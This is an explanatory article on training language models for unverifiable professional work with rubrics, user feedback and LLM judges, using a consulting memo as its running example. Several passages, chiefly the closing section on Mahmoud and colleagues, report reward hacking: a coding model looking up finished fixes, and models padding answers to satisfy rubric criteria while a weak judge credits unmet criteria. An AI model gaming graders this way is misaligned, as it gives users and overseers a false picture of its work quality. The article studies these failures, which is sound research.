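# Training AI on professional work that has no automatic check: reward signals from user feedback and observation

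## Why some professional work has no automatic check

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the recent progress in language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, has come from this method. It worked first in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer. A lot of office work, such as writing a legal memo or an investment note, has no such check. Companies and researchers have therefore tried to build scores from criteria that experts write down and from what people type, change, accept, delete or complain about while they work.

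### Attempt, score, update

Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe a training task as a prompt and a grader. The model attempts the prompt many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training process uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. People in the field call the model in training the policy and the score its reward signal.

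The update depends on how an attempt compares with the others. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) defines the basic quantity, the advantage, as the attempt's reward minus a baseline. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, which can serve as the baseline. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +0.75, and the update makes its steps more probable. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25, and its steps become less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to want tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

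In mathematics and code, the grader can be a verifier, an automatic check with a definite answer. Brown, who leads applied research at the training-software company Prime Intellect, lists the usual ones: comparing a solution's final number with the answer key, running the test suite on the code, or comparing the final state of a database with the expected state. A verifier costs little to run and returns the same result every time, so a laboratory can apply it to millions of attempts. Where no verifier exists, the grader is often a judge, a language model that decides whether the work meets each of the weighted criteria in a written rubric.

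Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score without producing what people want. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a coding model can hack its reward by looking up the finished fix in later versions of the project it is supposed to repair. Their interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

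Automatic checks are also proxies for good work, and less reliable ones than people tend to assume. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines the test code for 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. In 13 of them, a program could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task is to write a script that uploads a table of users. Its six tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none of them compares the rows. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers audited 138 coding problems and found that 59.4% had flaws in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible to pass. OpenAI had picked those 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the rate for the full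 set of 500 is probably lower.

### A market-entry memo

Suppose a consultant asks a model for a ten-page memo on whether a client that makes water filters should start selling them in Vietnam.

A program can check that the memo's tables add up and that its tariff rates match the published schedule, but it can't check whether the advice is sound. If the client goes ahead, the result will take years to appear and will depend on many things besides the memo. Nobody will find out what would have happened if the client decides to stay out.

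Some professional work also lacks an agreed professional standard. One partner at a consulting firm wants the recommendation in the first line, followed by two pages of reasons. Another partner, with the same twenty years of experience, would send that version back because it has no model of the market's size.

The client has also not fully stated what it wants. It asked whether to enter Vietnam but did not mention that its board has ruled out joint ventures, or that its bank will read the memo before lending. Hua and colleagues, drawing on research into how organisations coordinate, argue that work is complete only when the next person can inspect and use it. The bank, for example, has to verify the market-size figure, so it cannot use even a correct figure if the memo gives no source.

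These gaps need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. Even if the client wrote down everything it wanted, the two partners might still rank the same pair of memos differently. If the partners then agreed on a standard, there would still be no program that could apply it.

### How much work is like this

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to measure the problem for the whole US economy. They rated how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for each of the 17,951 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. They gave zero to the 40.7% of tasks that need a body and scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as whether software can simulate the setting and how quickly feedback arrives.

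The verification scale runs from 1, where only rare experts can judge the work and they disagree, to 10, where the check is fully deterministic. The digital tasks averaged 4.5, with a median of 4, and three quarters scored 6 or lower. They scored much higher on whether the work leaves something concrete to inspect, with a median of 7. The memo fits that pattern because it can be inspected but there is no sure way to grade it. Occupation matters as much as the form of the task. Preparing reports is highly trainable when a statistical assistant formats tables, but much less so when a chief sustainability officer weighs qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties.

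A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned all of these marks, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave a comparison with human experts to future work. The model was also told to give credit for judges, rubrics and any method plausible within five years. So a 6 does not mean that a verifier exists, and the figures probably overstate how many tasks have one today.

The market for training tasks shows where laboratories have found something to check. Barber and Denain report that mathematics and code came first and that enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records, are now a major growth area. One founder said laboratories are interested in these workflows because they favour work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Most of these jobs end in a state that a program can compare with a reference. The list also includes "generating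 slides from a brief", but it is much harder to see what a grader would compare for that task. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so writing a careful grader for every kind of memo would also get expensive quickly.

### How far experts agree

The best evidence on professional standards comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's collection of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's deliverable with a human's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

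A verdict counted as 1 if the expert preferred the model's version, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between them. Pairs of experts averaged 70.8% agreement, and an automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts. Coin tosses would average 50%, so the experts agreed more than chance would predict but were far less consistent than a verifier.

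Close calls explain more of the disagreement between graders than vague instructions do. Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. This is a problem for training, because each update depends on differences between several attempts by the same model at the same task, and those attempts tend to be similar. Agreement on such pairs could well be lower than 71%.

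Patwardhan and colleagues also tested incomplete requests. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out things like where to find the data and what format the reader expected. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

One apparent solution is to grade each deliverable against specific pass-or-fail criteria instead of asking which deliverable is better. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of visual office work, used about 71 of these criteria per deliverable, such as whether a computed value falls within a stated tolerance, and applied GDPval's agreement measure to the grades. In a study of 50 tasks, experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, and a judge agreed with them 96.2% of the time.

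But those experts all worked from a list of criteria that somebody else had written. The study shows that they can agree on whether a deliverable meets the criteria, but it did not test whether they would have chosen the same ones. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark built on business cases, comes closer to testing this because its graders wrote their own rubrics before scoring. Their scores were within ten percentage points of each other in only 46.7% of pairs, and human and automated scores were that close in 40%. On one case, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. This suggests that the two partners would agree on whether the memo contains a market-size model but still disagree about whether it needs one.

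The same disagreement appears in the rankings of current models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test that reuses the 220 GDPval tasks. A panel of judges compares pairs of deliverables, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on this test than the model before it, but about 90 points higher on a test of projects that run for several weeks. On the second test, its analysis improved but its presentation got worse. The tasks differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone asking whether Astra writes better memos would first have to decide how much presentation counts.

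### The case for capturing judgments during the work

The graders discussed so far all judge work after it is finished. Context's *The reward desert* (2026) argues that this is the underlying problem, because most of the facts that make a memo right are available only while someone is writing it. For example, a partner may have approved an exception in a hallway, or an analyst may have chosen certain companies for comparison because of something the client said the week before. An expert who reads the memo a month later can judge how well it reads, but can't tell whether it was the right memo without knowing those facts.

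*Context* applies the same objection to the alternatives. A training environment for due diligence can teach due diligence in general, but not how a particular firm does it. Simulated work covers the common cases but misses the exceptions, and logs record what people did without their reasons. The essay concludes that the only clean signal comes from people accepting, editing and rejecting outputs during real work.

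Context sells software that collects that signal. The essay also says that companies selling labelling as a separate service cannot fix the problem, a conclusion that favours Context as their competitor, and it reports no experiment. These concerns don't make the argument wrong, and its point that later graders don't know the circumstances of the work seems right. If the Vietnam memo left out the country's largest distributor because the client had fallen out with it, a later grader who didn't know this would mark it as an omission.

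The case for the remedy is weaker, because a click on "accept" is also a proxy. The consultant may accept the memo because the client's call starts in ten minutes, or accept it and fix the errors later in another program. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable for the first time, and few people will spend that long before they click. The click also doesn't record the hallway conversation, so if nobody types the reason for the exception, neither the software that was open at the time nor the later grader has a record of it.

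But Brown points out that later events can show exactly where an agent went wrong, using evidence that nobody had when it acted. If customs officials reject the memo's tariff rate three months later, anyone who reviews the memo after that knows something the consultant did not. A company that can collect judgments both during and after the work has little reason to discard either, since the earlier ones preserve some of the reasoning and the later ones can take results into account. Barber and Denain note that model developers with their own products, such as the coding-tool company Cursor, can already turn user data into training tasks.

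### Feedback as evidence about an unknown reward

If every signal is a proxy, it helps to have a way of saying how much each one reveals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply one. They wrote about robots, but the idea carries over. Nobody observes what a person really wants, only what the person does. So treat the action as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people usually, though not always, choose options that serve them well:

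P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r is a guess about what the person values, c is the option they chose, and r(c) is how good the outcome of that option would be if the guess were right. The sum runs over every option c′ they had. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best one.

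The options in a choice need not be visible. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so they have in effect chosen stopping over whatever the robot was about to do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a guess r after seeing the choice c is proportional to P(c | r) times the probability of r beforehand.

Now suppose the client gets the ten-page memo and deletes a five-page section on competitors. The client may have wanted a shorter memo, or the section may have been wrong. The table lists an invented value for each option under both explanations, along with the resulting probabilities when β = 1.

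| What the client could do | Value if the client wants brevity | Value if the section is wrong | Probability if the client wants brevity | Probability if the section is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the memo alone | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Delete the competitor section | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Trim every section by half | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

A client who wants brevity does best by trimming evenly, which keeps something on every subject, but an even trim would leave half of the errors in a bad section. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the deletion raises the probability that the section is wrong to 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.24), or about 76%. If past experience had suggested a 70% chance that the client wanted brevity, the same deletion would raise that probability to only 58%.

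The answer depends on what the software records. If it logs only that the memo shrank by half, deleting and trimming look the same, and the probability of "wrong" stays at about 50%.

The figure also depends on which options the system assumes the client had. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk for any set of choices that nobody observes directly. Suppose the client was reading on a phone and could only delete whole sections. Without the third row, the correct figure is 55%, and a system that still assumed three options would be far too confident at 76%. Raising β to 3 would increase that mistaken figure to 95%.

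The formula also divides all of the probability among the explanations on the list. The section might be accurate but confidential, but that explanation gets zero probability if nobody listed it.

Suppose a client cuts the section on competitors from a memo, and the cut is wrongly read as a preference for brevity. A model rewarded for brevity will write shorter memos for every client and keep making the same mistakes about competitors. If the client also comments that two of the companies in the section left Vietnam last year, brevity becomes a poor explanation for the cut, and the reward signal can target the facts in the section instead of the length of the memo.

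## Rubrics written by experts: medical and scientific answers

When a client deletes a section of a memo without comment, the reason is unclear. A rubric leaves less to guesswork, because somebody lists what a good answer contains before the model writes one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such lists to train a model on medical and scientific questions. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Their employer, Scale AI, sells training data and custom models, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

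### How a rubric becomes a reward

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. It then recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

GPT-4o, not a doctor, wrote the rubric for this question. It received the question, the reference answer and instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria that a reader without medical training could check, labeling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall and giving it a weight. Among its seven criteria, recommending about 150 is essential (weight 5), explaining why the first dose is partial is important (weight 4), and interpreting the base deficit is optional (weight 2). Gunjal and colleagues used this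 method to collect about 20,000 medical rubrics and another 20,000 for science, with o3-mini writing the science criteria. The expertise comes from the reference answers, which experts or stronger models provided.

A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then grades each attempt. In the explicit version of the method, it answers yes or no for each criterion separately, and a program adds up the results:

r = Σ (w · c) / Σ w

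Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from long and short rubrics comparable. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the generated weights with one fixed number per label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall.

In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge decides, without a formula, how much a missing dose should lower the rating. Anyone can trace an explicit score to the criteria that failed, but its weighted sum gives full credit for a good explanation even when the dose is wrong. A judge rating the whole answer can decide that the wrong dose makes the explanation worthless.

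Faults complicate the formula. Suppose the rubric for the memo on water filters in Vietnam lists three things to include: a recommendation backed by a profit estimate (weight 5), a sourced figure for the market's size (3) and the tariff rates (2). It also lists one fault to avoid, recommending a joint venture (−4). If −4 goes straight into the formula, a memo that meets the first and third criteria but recommends a joint venture scores (5 + 2 − 4)/(5 + 3 + 2 − 4) = 3/6, or 0.50. Without the fault, the same memo would score 7/6, which is more than full marks.

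Gunjal and colleagues say they avoid this by rewording each pitfall as something to achieve, such as "avoids recommending a joint venture", and giving it a positive weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula that gives an answer points for each fault it avoids. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a collection of legal and financial questions, instead follows OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench in subtracting points for faults and dividing the total by the sum of the positive weights alone.

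| Scoring rule | Memo with the fault | Memo without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Add points for avoided faults, divide by all weights | (5 + 2) / 14 = 0.50 | (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 0.79 |
| Subtract points for faults, divide by positive weights | (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.30 | (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.70 |

The choice between these rules matters less for training than it appears from the table. Gunjal and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how far apart the rewards are). The second rule shifts and stretches the scores from the first, so the advantages come out the same. The rules do give different averages over many questions, because heavy faults can push a score below zero under the second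 rule.

Suppose four memos earn 3, 7, 11 and 14 of the 14 points. The average is 8.75, so the memo with 7 points has an advantage of about −0.4 and training makes it less likely, even though a proper profit estimate supports its recommendation. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that every word of an answer shares the same advantage. The update therefore makes the profit estimate less likely along with the joint venture. Training can separate the two only over many attempts, as they appear in different combinations.

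Partial credit still helps, because it produces differences between attempts that would all fail a pass-or-fail check. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of passing on each of eight attempts, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. In Bansal and colleagues' training runs, attempts received different scores in 6.5% of groups with a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% with a graded reward.

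### What the training achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps. For comparison, they trained the same model on direct ratings, where the judge scores an answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The implicit version did best, scoring up to 31% higher than direct rating on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. These are percentages of the direct-rating score, so the gains in points are smaller.

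GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so some of the 31% could come from quirks in how it grades. The 7% on GPQA-Diamond is less exposed to this problem because that test has an answer key.

A second experiment helps separate the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

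| What the model learned from | Score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the direct rating raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. A good part of the headline gain therefore seems to come from showing the judge what an expert would say, in either form. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from reference answers, which is surprising because HealthBench grades answers by physicians' criteria.

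Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors. But removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because a model struggles to predict which mistakes are worth listing. Inconsistent wording may also have played a part. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault (the answer doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection), while the one in a chemistry rubric describes avoiding a fault. A judge that treated both as things to achieve would reward an answer that left out the risk of overcorrection.

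Rubrics also helped smaller and cheaper judges. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 make each one worse, for example by cutting a safety warning. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. The gains were less consistent when these judges supplied the reward for training. Rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Still, the smallest judge with a rubric produced a better model than any judge without one, including GPT-4o-mini, whose trained model scored 25.3%.

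### Criteria from physicians, lawyers and bankers

HealthBench is the best-known collection of rubrics written by people. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations. For PRBench, 182 practitioners in law and finance each wrote questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them, then listed 10 to 30 criteria per question. They first assigned each criterion one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then gave it a weight between −10 and 10. One detrimental criterion is mentioning a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

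*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the Vietnam memo. The researchers asked professionals in consulting, finance, physics and chemistry for tasks they might give a junior colleague, each leading to a report of several pages. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, the professionals could not use language models, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the rubric criteria as needing improvement. *BankerToolBench* (2026) covers investment banking in even finer detail and grades spreadsheets and slide decks.

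The table shows how often people agreed when they graded the same work against the same criteria. Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Collection | Criteria per task | Agreement between human graders |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | about 10 | 55–75% |
| PRBench | 10–30 | κ = 0.59 |
| BankerToolBench | about 150 | 84.6%, κ = 0.69–0.82 |
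| ProfBench | 15–60 | κ = 0.91 |

ProfBench's high agreement figure is probably due largely to its narrow criteria. One criterion checks whether a memo on a vaccine fund says that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Two graders will rarely disagree about whether a memo includes that statement. Only 3% of the criteria concern style, so the figure is little evidence of whether graders would agree on how well a memo is written.

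Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined why the figure was lower in medicine. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree on the right reply to a patient who left something out than to agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying it would not remove most disagreements.

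A model judge can replace the human grader with little loss by these measures. On PRBench, the judge o4-mini agreed with the experts slightly more (κ = 0.60) than the experts agreed with each other. Expertise therefore matters most in writing the criteria. An independent expert accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as accurate and relevant, but accepting a criterion is easier than thinking of it.

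### Rubrics that a model writes alone

At 10 to 20 hours per task, experts cannot write rubrics for the thousands of questions that training needs. Several projects therefore split the work between experts and models. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafts criteria from an expert's reference answer, and experts then refine and weight them. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), finance experts write general principles for investment research, models write every criterion, and the experts screen the results.

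The cheapest option is to have a model write the rubric from the question alone. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, this approach scored 32.0%, compared with 35.9% when the model also had a reference answer and 23.9% with no rubric. A model-written rubric therefore helped even without an expert's answer, perhaps because a list makes the judge check particular points instead of forming a general impression.

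*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI judges pick the better answer less often with rubrics they write themselves than with rubrics written by people. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looked better, for instance because it was longer or sounded more confident. People wrote a short rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Gemini 3 Pro picked the better answer 57.3% of the time with no rubric, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with the human one. All seven judges did 22 to 28 points worse with their own rubrics than with the human ones, and generating more rubrics or revising them didn't close the gap.

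One request in the collection, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model overlooked the missing rate, which its rubric should have tested for, and wrote a rubric that checks the arithmetic. Under that rubric, an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total passes, while one that asks for the rate fails.

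Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh, since their annotators kept only essential requirements and an extra criterion can still be valid. The omissions are more serious because they can let errors pass, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a factual error passes because no criterion covers it.

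A missing reference lowered scores by only 4 points in training, while a judge's own rubric lowered them by more than 20 in RubricBench. The two scores measure different things, and RubricBench chose pairs that would mislead a careless judge. Ordinary attempts at a medical question are probably less misleading.

### Work without a textbook

Medicine and law have shared standards that make rubrics easier to write. The bicarbonate rubric can specify a dose because medicine has a formula and a customary first step. A lawyer writing a criterion can cite a statute, which other lawyers will have studied for their licensing exams.

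Even the trials outside medicine used tasks with something close to an answer key. Scale AI trained a small model on 51 legal cases and tested it on 41. In each case, the model had to analyse a dispute that a court had already decided, and one of the criteria was predicting the winner. Its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 79.5%, above GPT-4.1's 76.9%. Those percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, so the small model beat GPT-4.1 by one case.

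Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their verdicts, then turned the explanations into a rubric. The rubric's graded reward improved search results by up to 6% over a pass-or-fail reward. But the training data were general-knowledge questions with known answers, and part of the reward checked whether the search had found those answers. The experiment suggests that a little expert judgment can help a lot, though it doesn't show this for financial advice.

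Investment banking has strong conventions but no written code comparable to law. Before the rubrics for BankerToolBench were settled, committees of bankers graded each other's work without fixed criteria to find out what they objected to. They also reviewed earlier benchmarks and complained that rubrics with too few criteria could give high scores to unusable work. One of those benchmarks, *APEX-Agents* (2026), averages 4 criteria per task across banking, law and consulting, compared with 150 for BankerToolBench. Some of the difference arises because the answer to many of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents is a single number. The rest comes from a choice between covering only what makes the work complete and covering everything a client might notice.

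The criteria are vaguer in consulting. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), consultants scored each response from 0 to 3 on five general qualities, such as the rigour of the analysis. Only one consultant graded each response, so nobody knows whether a second would have given the same scores.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains why vague criteria are a problem. If a criterion requires the answer to attribute the expansion of freezing water to hydrogen bonding, the judge only has to look for that explanation. If it only requires the explanation to be scientifically accurate, the judge has to work out what is accurate. Open-ended requests tend to produce vague criteria. When the team trained a model with rubrics for ordinary open-ended requests, its score on a set of hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 68.6. When they first rewrote the requests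 as specific scenarios with a definite core answer, the score rose to 76.5. Rewriting requests is a good way to build training data, but users will still ask open-ended questions, such as whether the water-filter company should enter Vietnam.

Either of the two consulting partners could write a clear rubric for that memo, but each rubric would train a model to write for the partner who wrote it. Neither would think to list the joint venture as a fault unless the client had mentioned its board's decision.

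A fixed list of criteria also gives no credit for a good idea that its author didn't foresee. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) raises this objection about creative writing. If a memo advised the company to license its filter design to a Vietnamese manufacturer instead of exporting, that might be the best advice the client could get, but neither partner's rubric would give it any points.

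## What models learned when trained against rubrics

A model trained against a fixed list of criteria may learn to earn points without writing a better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published in May 2026, measures how often this happens and separates two causes. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important.

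### One judge for the reward, three to check it

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model that Gunjal's team used, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with model-written rubrics. They ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

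A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same criteria. Their grades were not used in training, so a gap between the reward and the panel's score must come from the judge. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

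The panel can also be wrong. Each panel model scored about 80 out of 100 against the verdicts of medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge also scored about 80, and the weak one about 75. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel's main advantage is that it has three models instead of one.

### How often the judge gave credit wrongly

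Every 25 training steps, the team looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge newly credits the water-filter memo for its profit estimate (weight 5), its sourced market-size figure (3) and its tariff rates (2). If all three panel judges find that the market figure has no source, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If any panel judge accepts the figure, the rate is zero, so the measure probably undercounts the errors.

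| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% on medical questions and rose by about 25 points.

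The rate could rise even if the model wasn't getting better at fooling the judge, because once real improvements run out, the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of any new apparent gains. But the medical model also declined on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training. When trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6%. So the later training with the weak judge did some harm, although the model still finished well above where it started.

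GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The examples here apply these kinds of error to the memo.

| Error | Share of cases | What the criterion requires | What the memo contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | A recommendation on entering Vietnam, with a profit estimate to support it | A recommendation without an estimate |
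| Treating something implicit as if it were explicit | 34.6% | The tariff rate on imported filters | A total import cost, from which the judge assumes that the writer knew the rate |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The size of Vietnam's market for household water filters | The size of its market for bottled water |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The first type, giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, is surprising because the grading instructions already prohibited it. Rubric writers could make this error less likely by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

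### When the rubric itself is the problem

A perfect judge would still reward the wrong thing if the rubric were incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The three frontier models judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

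The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over the same training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The proposed explanation is that rubrics mostly reward including things. Across 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalize faults, such as false statements. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good memo should contain, but not every way it might mislead its reader. Under such a rubric, a model could add tariff tables, risks and competitors until it had covered every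 item, and lose very little of its score if several were wrong.

The changes during training fit this explanation. The trained model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the fault criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise, so the model seems more likely to have padded its answers than to have lost medical knowledge.

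Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations. They did not retrain the model on a rubric that gives more weight to faults, which would be the obvious test. They also trained only once in each setting.

The 78.4% figure also needs some care because the judges without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. An answer nearly three times as long was likely to score lower under those instructions. No doctors compared the answers. On HealthBench conversations, where the same model's answers grew by only 1.7 times, its overall rating also fell, but by much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

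Training with a stronger judge also reduced the drop in overall ratings. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### A signal for when to stop

If a model gets worse late in training, the simplest remedy is to stop earlier. Under a weak judge, the reward keeps rising until the end, so it can't show when to stop, and running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the probabilities the model assigns to its own words can indicate when to stop.

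They put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the difference:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose a typical token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means the model writes much the same answer with or without the rubric.

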